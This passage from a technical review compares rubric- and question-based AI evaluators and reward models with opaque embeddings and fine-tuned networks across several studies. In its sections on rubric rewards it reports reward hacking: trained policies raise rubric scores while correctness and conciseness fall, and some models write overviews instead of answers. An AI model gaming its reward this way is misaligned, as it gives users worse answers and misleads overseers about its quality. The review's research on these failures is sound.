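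| Study | What the question-based model fits to source labels | Opaque baseline | Does the same answerer also predict the label directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leite and colleagues | nothing | fine-tuned RoBERTa | yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | the readout | CNN on BERT embeddings | no, only GPT-3 |
| Eltanbouly and colleagues | the readout | trained network (ProTACT) | yes |
| Kumar and colleagues | all of the fine-tuning | same model without traits | no; GPT-4.1 rates the traits, other models grade directly |

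In the misinformation study's control, the same LLaMa 2 model answers only one question, whether the article contains misinformation. Its score of 0.57 doesn't depend on a training collection, so it applies to the transfer test too. RoBERTa scores 0.32 higher than this control on familiar data but about 0.10 lower on new data, so the gap reverses even without credibility signals. The language model alone accounts for about a third of PASTEL's lead over RoBERTa on new data. The rest comes from the 19 questions and the way PASTEL combines them, although a poor cut-off may be lowering the control's score.

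The transfer results include only RoBERTa as a baseline. BERT would have been a fairer one because it has the same in-distribution score as PASTEL.

In the essay study, the control has the opposite bias, because the readout on the question answers was trained on thousands of human grades and the language model that grades directly was given none. Across the three language models, the readout scores 0.02 to 0.14 higher in QWK than direct grading. Part of this gain may come from learning how strict the graders are rather than from splitting the rubric into questions. A fairer control would use the same source essays to fit a small correction to the direct grades.

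The depression study comes closest to fitting both approaches equally, because the readouts with and without symptoms are trained on the same labelled users. The reversal there is small, about 0.03 in AUROC. The study's comparison with GPT-3 adds little, because GPT-3 was given four examples per class and far fewer posts per user, and a different model detected the symptoms. On balanced samples, GPT-3 scored between 0.49 and 0.61 in F1, while the symptom scores reached 0.62 to 0.85.

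The misinformation, depression and essay studies all lack a linear probe on a frozen embedding. This matters because fine-tuning can make an opaque model more fragile, as it did on the reversed X-rays. A better experiment would take the embedding from the model that answers the questions, then use the same labelled articles to fit one linear readout to the embedding and another to the answers. If PASTEL's advantage came mostly from not using labels, the readout on the 19 answers would also lose much of its accuracy on a new collection of articles.

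## Do rubric ratings predict AI performance on unseen benchmarks better than embeddings do?

In the misinformation study, only the opaque model learned from labels. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) trains both kinds of model on the same labels. Each input is a test item for language models, and its label is whether a particular language model answers it correctly. A good predictor could warn a user about a likely mistake in advance, but only if it also works on items unlike the ones it learned from.

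### How ADeLe rates test items

The collection, called ADeLe for "annotated demand levels", contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated every item on 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning or working out what another person believes, and five cover knowledge of particular fields. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks) and volume (how long a competent person would need). A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for an item with four options.

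The ratings go from 0 to 5. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Five members of the team rated a sample of 900 items and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good.

The readout is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each of 15 language models, from Babbage, which answers 10% of the items correctly, to OpenAI's o1, which answers 84%. They compared the ratings with two opaque rivals:

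- *GloVe* is a set of word vectors from 2014 in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. A second random forest receives the average vector of all the words in the item. This is a frozen embedding with the same kind of readout as the ratings.
- *LLaMA-3.1-8B* is a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the full text of the item.

### Three distances from the training data

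The in-distribution (ID) test uses random splits of all the items. A harder test holds out whole tasks, such as the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. The hardest test holds out whole benchmarks. The averages below weight each language model by its accuracy, so o1 counts about eight times as much as Babbage.

| AUROC | Ratings | GloVe | Fine-tuned LLaMA | Gap, GloVe | Gap, LLaMA |
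|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 | −0.034 | +0.001 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 | −0.070 | −0.022 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 | −0.267 | −0.055 |

On new benchmarks, AUROC is 0.148 lower than on in-distribution data for the LLaMA embeddings and 0.092 lower for the rubric ratings. The two have almost the same in-distribution score, so a different starting point can't explain why the embeddings lose more. The ratings are more robust here, but they still lose over a quarter of their lead over chance.

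One likely shortcut is to recognise the benchmark from an item's wording, which often reveals it, and predict that benchmark's average success rate. Zhou and colleagues likewise think that the ratings reduce overfitting to features that stop being useful when the benchmark changes. A baseline given only the benchmark's name would show how much of the ID score comes from this shortcut.

Even the hardest test, which holds out one benchmark, is easier than it sounds because similar benchmarks can remain in the training data. Six of the 20 benchmarks come from one collection of tests about time and dates, and another four come from one collection of human exams.

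A useful predictor should also give realistic probabilities. *Expected calibration error* measures this by sorting the predictions into ten ranges (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and comparing the average prediction in each range with the share of items that the language model answered correctly:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |share correct in b − average prediction in b|

where n_b is the number of items in range b and N the total.

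| Calibration error | Ratings | GloVe | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities are off by about 4 percentage points with the ratings and 12 with LLaMA. This matters when setting a threshold, such as using a model only when its predicted chance of success is above 90%. But low calibration error alone doesn't make a predictor useful. On familiar data, a predictor that gives every item the average success rate has almost no calibration error, yet its AUROC is 0.5.

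### Why GloVe scores below chance

GloVe's AUROC on new benchmarks averages 0.480 and is only 0.398 for GPT-4o. The testing method could produce scores this low, so they aren't enough to conclude that the embedding learned a shortcut that then reversed.

Suppose a language model answers 90% of one benchmark correctly and 50% of another of equal size. A predictor that learns only the average success rate in its training data will predict 50% for the easy benchmark when trained on the hard one, and 90% for the hard benchmark when trained on the easy one. Pooling the two sets of predictions gives an AUROC of 0.26. With 20 benchmarks the predictions differ much less, but holding out an easy benchmark still lowers the average of the remaining data, and AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions.

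Zhou and colleagues seem to pool predictions this way, since their ID calibration plots count all 16,108 items for each language model. The effect would hurt every predictor, especially one with little other information. The gap of −0.267 for GloVe may therefore exaggerate how badly the embedding ranks items. Calculating AUROC within each held-out benchmark and then averaging would avoid the problem. It would also show whether the ratings distinguish hard items from easy ones in the same benchmark, or mainly hard benchmarks from easy ones.

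### Which language models the ratings predict well

For all 15 language models, the ratings predicted performance on new benchmarks better than fine-tuned LLaMA did, but the margin varied widely. All the models answered the same items, so the 15 results are not independent.

| Language model | Share of items correct | Ratings, ID | Ratings, new benchmarks | LLaMA, ID | LLaMA, new benchmarks | Gap, new benchmarks |
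|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.882 | 0.826 | 0.879 | 0.740 | −0.086 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.870 | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.712 | −0.106 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70% | 0.828 | 0.691 | 0.829 | 0.673 | −0.018 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.853 | 0.710 | 0.848 | 0.704 | −0.006 |

The last two are reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before answering. The average gap is −0.02 across the six reasoning models and −0.08 across the other nine. The fine-tuned LLaMA predictor loses about the same amount in both groups (0.15 and 0.14), but the ratings lose 0.13 for reasoning models and 0.05 for the others, so nearly all of the difference comes from the ratings.

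Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why the ratings do worse on new benchmarks. First, the training data leave large parts of the "demand space" empty. Many benchmarks have quite different combinations of ratings, so a new one may contain combinations missing from the forest's training data. Second, there are too few very hard items, since even at level 5 the best models still succeed fairly often. Zhou and colleagues expect that better coverage could bring the OOD score up to the ID level, but they have not shown this.

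Both reasons are plausible for the average drop, but they don't fully explain why reasoning models differ from the rest. All 15 language models took the same test, so coverage of the demand space is the same for each. A shortage of hard items should matter most for the most accurate models, yet the Qwen model in the table has a much larger drop than GPT-4o and Llama 405B, which have about the same accuracy. Perhaps the relation between the ratings and success varies more across benchmarks for reasoning models, for instance because chain-of-thought training helps with some kinds of demanding item and not others.

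All 15 models date from early 2025 or earlier. Newer models would presumably fail on fewer of these items, which would make their failures harder to learn from.

### What happens with a different rater or readout

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the final version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* in *Nature*. The ratings scored nearly the same as in the preprint, with 0.838 on familiar data, 0.811 on new tasks and 0.747 on new benchmarks. The supplement adds several variants that help show where the advantage comes from. The last row below repeats the preprint's result for comparison.

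| AUROC | ID | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers, GPT-4o as rater | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as rater | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B as rater | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
| Logistic regression instead of a forest | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| The six most important numbers | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
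| One rating of general difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

For the general difficulty rating, the supplement's captions seem to swap the labels of the two harder tests, but the two scores are so close that this makes no practical difference.

GPT-4o is a much stronger model than LLaMA-3.1-8B, so the original comparison could have favoured the ratings because GPT-4o produced them. The third row tests this by using LLaMA-3.1-8B as the rater. The gap between the fine-tuned model and the ratings is then +0.037 on familiar data, +0.024 on new tasks and −0.022 on new benchmarks. It changes by −0.059 from familiar data to new benchmarks, compared with −0.056 when GPT-4o provides the ratings. A better rater therefore raises the ratings' score in all three settings but has little effect on how the gap changes.

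The general difficulty rating comes from asking GPT-4o to rate an item's difficulty from 1 to 5. Its score drops by only 0.03 between familiar data and new benchmarks, where this single number does slightly better than a fine-tuned network with 8 billion parameters. Adding the detailed rubrics raises the score by 0.11 on familiar data but only by about 0.05 on new benchmarks.

Atypicality, volume and unguessability together score slightly higher than general difficulty on familiar data, but their score drops by 0.10 on new benchmarks. All these features are equally readable, so readability can't explain why the difficulty rating is more stable. A difficulty rating probably keeps its relation to success across benchmarks better than measurements of an item's length or number of options do.

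Zhou and colleagues also made predictions without a trained readout. They defined a language model's ability a_i on each rubric as roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. If the item's rating on that rubric is d_i, the predicted chance that the model meets the demand is 1/(1 + e^−(a_i − d_i)). Suppose there are four rubrics, on which the model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and the item has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The four chances are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their ordinary average is 0.67, which seems too high for an item with a demand far above the model's ability. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried means that give more weight to low values. The best of these raises each chance to the power of 0.25, averages the results and raises that average to the power of 4, which gives 0.57 here.

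When it includes all the rubrics and the chance of a correct guess, this formula reaches an average AUROC of 0.757. This isn't a true out-of-distribution result, because the abilities are estimated from the same collection of items. But 18 abilities are too few to encode the results on thousands of individual items, so much of the information in the ratings seems usable without fitting weights to particular benchmarks.

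The ratings' small advantage for o1 is less robust because it depends on using both a random forest and GPT-4o's ratings. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for o1 is 0.673 with DeepSeek-V3 as rater and 0.607 with logistic regression, both below fine-tuned LLaMA's 0.704. With logistic regression, the ratings predict performance less well than LLaMA for four of the six reasoning models.

### The missing embedding

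GloVe is a poor representative of embeddings. An average of word vectors ignores word order, so "all A are B" and "all B are A" get the same vector, although the difference may decide whether a logic puzzle is solvable. GloVe performs worse than the ratings even on familiar data, where a good embedding usually performs better. The supplement to the *Nature* paper still compares the ratings with GloVe and fine-tuned LLaMA as the opaque methods and includes no modern frozen embedding.

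Fine-tuned LLaMA can't stand in for a frozen embedding, because fine-tuning may have made it more fragile, as happened with the reversed X-rays. A simple readout on LLaMA's frozen embedding might score slightly lower on familiar benchmarks but lose less on new ones. The results are therefore evidence that rubric ratings transfer better than one fine-tuned network, by about 0.05 in AUROC, but they don't show that ratings transfer better than embeddings in general.

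### Asking a model about its own answer

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, made a comparison with a frozen representation. Their method, QueRE, also predicts whether a language model's answer is correct, but it questions the model after it has answered. If x is the original question, a the model's answer and q_j a follow-up question, the feature is

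z_j = P(yes | x, a, q_j)

QueRE asks a model roughly 50 follow-up questions about its own answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?", and records the probability that the model says yes rather than no to each. GPT-4 wrote 40 of the questions. A linear readout then predicts correctness from these probabilities, the model's stated confidence before and after it sees its answer and, for tasks with fixed options, the probability of each option. ADeLe's ratings describe the item rather than a particular model's responses, and they are available before the model runs.

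The opaque baseline is a linear predictor on the model's hidden state, the internal vector it computes at the last word of the text. Sam and colleagues report that QueRE consistently predicts correctness better than the hidden state does on two collections of open-ended questions, Natural Questions and SQuAD, so the ID gap is negative. For tasks with fixed options, they claim only that QueRE is usually the best of the methods that don't need access to the model's internals.

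A model's answers to follow-up questions can be more informative than its hidden state because each question makes the model do more computation about its original answer, and a hidden state recorded earlier doesn't contain the results. A readout fitted to these answers also has far fewer weights to estimate than one fitted to the hidden state.

The hidden state isn't available for closed models such as GPT-4o-mini. QueRE's AUROC for that model is 0.732 on school mathematics and 0.792 on programming problems, while the best alternative reaches about 0.56 on each. The model's stated confidence in its answer has an AUROC of only 0.547 and 0.522, so the other features clearly contribute something, though it is less clear what they measure. A "yes" to the question about bias after an arithmetic problem is probably a poor measure of bias, and Sam and colleagues treat the answers as abstract inputs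 to the readout.

They also report that the predictors work well on new data sets and on models of other sizes, and attribute this to the small number of features. Questions have a practical advantage when the model size changes, because the same follow-up questions work for both the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 70-billion-parameter version. A readout trained on the hidden state of one can't run on the other, because the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions in the smaller model and 8,192 in the larger.

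Both readouts can run when the data set changes, and the hidden-state readout might transfer as well as QueRE does. A good OOD score for QueRE therefore doesn't by itself show that the gap moved in its favour. If QueRE transfers well because it has few features, then compressing the hidden state to about 50 dimensions before fitting the readout should help that readout too, without making its features readable.

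## What happens when outputs are selected to score well?

In the tests so far, the changed data came from another hospital, website or benchmark. A scoring model can also cause the shift. Developers often use its scores to choose among a language model's answers, or to train that model to write answers that score well. Answers with very high scores are rare in the scorer's training data, and they are more likely than other answers to be overrated.

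Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The highest score among 16 answers then averages √2 × 1.77 = 2.50, where 1.77 is the average maximum of 16 standard normal draws. On average, half of that score is quality and half is error. With 256 answers, the highest score averages about 4.0, of which 2.0 is error.

In this example, quality keeps rising even as the score increasingly overstates it. Quality would fall only if the very highest scores came mostly from errors in the score, or if something that raises the score, such as padding, also made the answer worse. A growing gap between score and quality is therefore weaker evidence of harm than a fall in quality.

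A *preference model* gives higher scores to the answers that people are likely to prefer. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly and shifts the distribution of answers further.

### Compositional preference models

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, built a preference model from question features. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 properties, such as whether it is helpful, factually correct or too long. The answer's length is the fourteenth feature. If r(y) is the vector of standardised features for answer y, the predicted probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

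1 / (1 + e^(−λ·(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

and a logistic regression fits the 14 weights in λ. The opaque rival is a standard preference model, made by fine-tuning Flan-T5-XL, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, to output a score. One compositional model uses the same Flan-T5-XL as its answerer and another uses GPT-3.5. The study has no linear probe on a frozen embedding.

The training data were 20,000 comparisons from each of two collections, HH-RLHF (conversations with an AI assistant) and SHP (replies to Reddit posts). A smaller Flan-T5 then wrote up to 256 answers to each of 100 new prompts, and Go and colleagues ran three tests on these answers.

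The first test measures how much a preference model depends on its particular training data. The researchers trained two models of each type on separate halves of 10,000 comparisons, then used one to select answers and the other to score them. As the number of candidate answers (n) rose to 256, the two standard models disagreed more and more, while the two compositional models using Flan-T5 stayed much closer to each other. The compositional models have only 14 coefficients and therefore little sampling error, which may explain why they agreed more. But both get their ratings from the same answerer. If it overrates a confident tone, both models will too, and the test will show no disagreement.

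In the second test, independently trained reference models selected the answers. These were opaque models trained on larger, more varied data. The compositional models' scores stayed closer to the reference scores than the standard model's did.

In the third test, Go and colleagues used a reference model as the "gold" standard of quality. They relabelled the training data with its preferences, trained each type of model on those labels, and checked whether the gold score rose with the model's own score under heavier selection. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.93 on both datasets for the Flan-T5 features, but 0.67 on HH-RLHF and 0.06 on SHP for the standard model. On SHP, selecting harder for the standard model's score did almost nothing to raise the gold score consistently. The GPT-3.5 features reached 0.98 or more, but only under selection up to n = 16, which is an easier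 test.

Finally, they compared the answer each model selected from 16 with one chosen at random from the same 16. A model that selected no better than chance would win half the time.

| Win rate at n = 16 | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 features | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Flan-T5 features | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard preference model | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Reference model (opaque, more training data) | 0.829 | 0.619 |

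With the same underlying network, the gap is −0.15 on HH-RLHF and −0.02 on SHP, where it is smaller than its standard error. The wins were judged by another language model, Claude 2, which was instructed to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. These are almost the same as four of the 13 rated properties, so the judge probably favoured the question features to some extent.

Opaque scorers can also work when outputs are selected to score well. The reference model, which is opaque, beats the Flan-T5 features on both collections, although it had far more training data.

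The list of questions also explains less of the advantage than the design suggests. With only the helpfulness rating, the Flan-T5 version has a win rate of 0.707 on HH-RLHF, which accounts for 0.12 of its 0.15 lead over the standard model. Much of the lead therefore seems to come from prompting a general-purpose language model for ratings instead of fine-tuning one on a small set of comparisons. Go and colleagues also suspect that their data set was too small for the standard model. The six leading features give a win rate of 0.754 and all 14 give 0.742, a difference well within the noise.

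### Features discovered without preference labels

Go and colleagues wrote their 13 properties by hand. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) used language models to find features. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes five features, and clustering then removes near-duplicates. The last stage adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that most helps another language model predict the text. This procedure doesn't use preference labels, although all 1,000 texts from each collection were answers that people had preferred. GPT-4 then rates answers on the chosen features, and a readout learns from preference pairs as before.

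| | HH-RLHF, accuracy | HH-RLHF, win rate | SHP, accuracy | SHP, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-written features | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 discovered features | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 discovered features | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 discovered features | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model picks the preferred answer. On SHP, going from 14 to 50 discovered features raises accuracy by 2 points but lowers the win rate after selection by 13.5 points. The five-feature model was also the most stable on SHP when Bravansky and colleagues repeated the test with two halves of the training data. They suspect that larger feature sets let the readout fit noise in the preferences. Choosing the number of features by accuracy on familiar pairs would have selected the version with the lowest win rate after selection.

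Every row in the table uses question features, so the results don't directly measure the gap between those features and an opaque preference model. The win rates also come from a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and are not comparable with those of Go and colleagues.

### Rubrics and checklists as training rewards

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model, now called the *policy*, to write high-scoring answers more often. The reward usually comes from a *scalar reward model*, an opaque preference model that outputs a single number. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that a single number hides which criterion decided a judgement, and notes that such models can fail on out-of-distribution data.

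The readable alternative is a rubric or checklist written for each prompt. A language model acts as the answerer and decides whether the answer y to prompt x meets each criterion. The reward is

r(x, y) = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

where s_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the criterion's weight.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward. Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, wrote checklists for 130,000 user instructions. It then scored pairs of answers from a 7-billion-parameter model from 0 to 100 on each item, and short programs helped to check items such as a required keyword. The smaller model was trained to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. For the baselines, two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, scored the answers instead. In another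 baseline, Qwen2.5-72B scored them without a checklist.

| Benchmark score after training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
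| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

(The published IFEval average for Skywork is 76.0, but its four component scores average 76.4.)

Only the checklists improve all five scores, but the average gain is a little over 3 points for both the checklists and Skywork. The first three benchmarks test whether answers obey explicit constraints, which are easy to turn into checklist items. Skywork does better on the two tests of general helpfulness. Using the judge without a checklist lowers every score, so the list of questions matters much more here than it did for the compositional preference models.

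In Viswanathan and colleagues' tests, accuracy on fixed pairs of answers was a poor guide to a scorer's value for training. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a scorer picks the better answer, ArmoRM averages about 90% over four categories and the checklists about 83%. Yet training with ArmoRM gives lower scores than training with checklists on four of the five benchmarks.

This training put fairly little pressure on the model to score well, because the pairs came from the original model and the policy could not keep searching for new ways to earn a high score. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly and stay on topic.

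### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why average accuracy can be such a poor guide. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model π₀. The optimal policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

If rewards for the original model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of answers receives 63% of the new policy's probability and the bottom half less than 1%. Ranking mistakes therefore matter mainly among the best answers. The analysis assumes that equally good answers always get the same reward, so it leaves out an obvious error, a preference for longer or more polished answers of the same quality.

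Rubrics are particularly weak at distinguishing strong answers, which often meet the same criteria. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both earned 18 of 20 points. A revised rubric, which asked for urgent imaging among other changes, gave them 25 and 22 of 27 points. Zhang and colleagues generate such revisions by showing GPT-4.1 two strong answers and asking it for criteria that distinguish them.

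They also trained opaque reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences and used each reward to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. The table gives win rates against a stronger model of the same size, and scores on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| Reward | Answers used to build it | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
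| Reward model | the policy's own | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro's | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model | both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric | none | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric | one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric | four pairs from a pool of strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The second and fifth rows give the closest comparison, since both rewards use one pair of Gemini answers per prompt and then score answers from a different, weaker model. The gap is −4.1 points in win rate and −0.037 on HealthBench. The reward model does better when it learns from the policy's own answers, which suggests that the change of source hurt its performance. A rubric criterion about imaging, by contrast, applies to answers from any model.

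A rubric written without looking at any answers does no better than most of the reward models, so readability alone isn't enough. The reward model was small, with 8 billion parameters and about 5,000 training pairs, whereas GPT-4.1-mini read every answer during training to produce the rubric reward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other teams have successfully trained reward models on up to 20 million examples. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, and HealthBench itself scores answers by criteria, so both measures may favour rubrics. Longer training eventually made all the policies worse, but the decline came later for those trained with the best rubrics.

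### When the policy learns to satisfy the rubric

A policy is *reward hacking* when it raises its reward without improving what the reward stands for, or while harming it. A rubric can be hacked because the answerer gives wrong answers or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

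A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the answerer. Three stronger models from different companies re-graded the answers at regular intervals. The measure is the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three reject.

| Share of new credits that the panel rejects | Medicine | Science |
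|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as answerer | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as answerer | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common mistake was giving credit to an answer that met only some of a criterion's requirements. Some of the rise may occur simply because genuine improvements run out first. But quality also fell. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

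A better answerer didn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

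One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% depends on the answer being correct or avoiding something. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Longer answers met more of the criteria for containing something and also included more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and each condition had only one training run.

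In the earlier review example, the questions missed the tone of the writing, which lowered performance by 5 points no matter how much the star changed. Under optimisation that loss can grow, because a policy can make the unmeasured properties worse to improve the measured ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria fails to capture some true reward function. The survey uses this result to argue against scalar rewards, but it applies equally to a fixed rubric.

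In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline on unfamiliar prompts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on one collection of medical rubrics and tested it every 20 steps on the hardest part of HealthBench. The score from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. In a parallel experiment on science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%, while the reward on familiar prompts stayed near 95%.

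A constant bias in the stronger judge could explain the difference between the two scores, but not why one falls as the other rises. Learned reward models show the same pattern. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with such a model for comparison. Their results therefore show that readable rewards fail when a policy is trained to maximize them, but not whether they fail sooner or later than opaque ones.

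The measured damage also depends heavily on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics raised rubric coverage by 5.5 points and lowered the score on physicians' criteria by 28.1 when one language model did the scoring. When the scoring was done by another model, from the same family as the training judge, coverage rose by 17.7 points and the score on physicians' criteria fell by only 8.2.

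To counter this, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. With 50% left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed in only 0.5³ = 12.5% of steps. Removing similar criteria as a block raises this to 50% and improved the results further.

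Random removal can't add a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to repair rubrics before training, and *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a second measurement to the reward. The latter divides each answer into units and calculates *precision*, the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and rubric coverage. With equal weights, an answer that meets every criterion but has 20 unnecessary or false units out of 40 would score 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 instead of 1. Padding then lowers the reward, as long as the answerer can recognise false or unnecessary units.

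## Can shortcuts enter the answers themselves?

A network may answer a readable question using something other than what the question asks about. For example, it may answer "Is the wing black?" from the scene behind the bird, as may have happened on TravelingBirds. A person who inspects the answers sees only "yes" and can't tell that it came from the background.

A shortcut can affect a question-based model's prediction in three ways. The answerer can use evidence that merely tends to accompany the right answer. A graded answer can leak extra information about the label. The readout can also put weight on a question about the shortcut itself, even when every answer is correct.

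### Answers from the wrong part of the image

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests the first route. It defines a concept's *local region* as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine the concept, such as the tail for tail colour. If an answerer uses only this region, changes elsewhere should not affect its answer.

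They made such changes in three ways. For *locality leakage*, they searched outside the region for the change that moved the concept score most, even if the resulting image resembled nothing in the data. For *locality intervention*, they compared real images with the same true answer and recorded the largest difference in score. For *locality masking*, they blacked out either the relevant part of the image or a part that belongs to another concept. The score should change a lot when the relevant part is blacked out and hardly at all when the other part is.

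| Average change in concept score | Relevant part hidden | Irrelevant part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes, standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes, standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds, standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |

(A label-free bottleneck gets its concepts from a language model and needs no human concept labels.)

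On the bird photographs, the choice of which part to hide made almost no difference. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same when the tail was hidden, and Raman and colleagues think the network infers the colour from the head and body. The small values in the first column are weak evidence by themselves, because any one bird lacks most of the attributes, and a correct "no" to "Is the tail red?" can stay "no" when the tail is hidden. But this doesn't explain why the two columns are nearly equal.

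The synthetic images contain a triangle or a square at each of several positions, and the shapes are independent, so there is no shortcut to learn. The standard network behaves correctly under masking. Yet the worst changes found by searching outside the region moved the average score by at least 0.4 in every network, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest ones, although all had perfect concept accuracy. Perfect answers on familiar images therefore don't show that an answerer ignores the rest of the image. But the search is adversarial, so its result is weak evidence of how often ordinary images would cause the same error.

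Raman and colleagues also show why training data may permit this. Suppose s other concepts each have a value that occurs in at least a share β of inputs and that predicts the concept in question with probability at least 1 − α. A predictor that uses only those other concepts can then have an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

If 20 features of the head and body occur independently, each present in a fifth of the birds and each right about the tail 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.8²⁰ = 0.06. An answerer could then be right about the tail 94% of the time without looking at it. More varied training data make this shortcut harder. In all three data sets tested, the in-distribution scores depended less on irrelevant features when the networks had seen more combinations of concepts.

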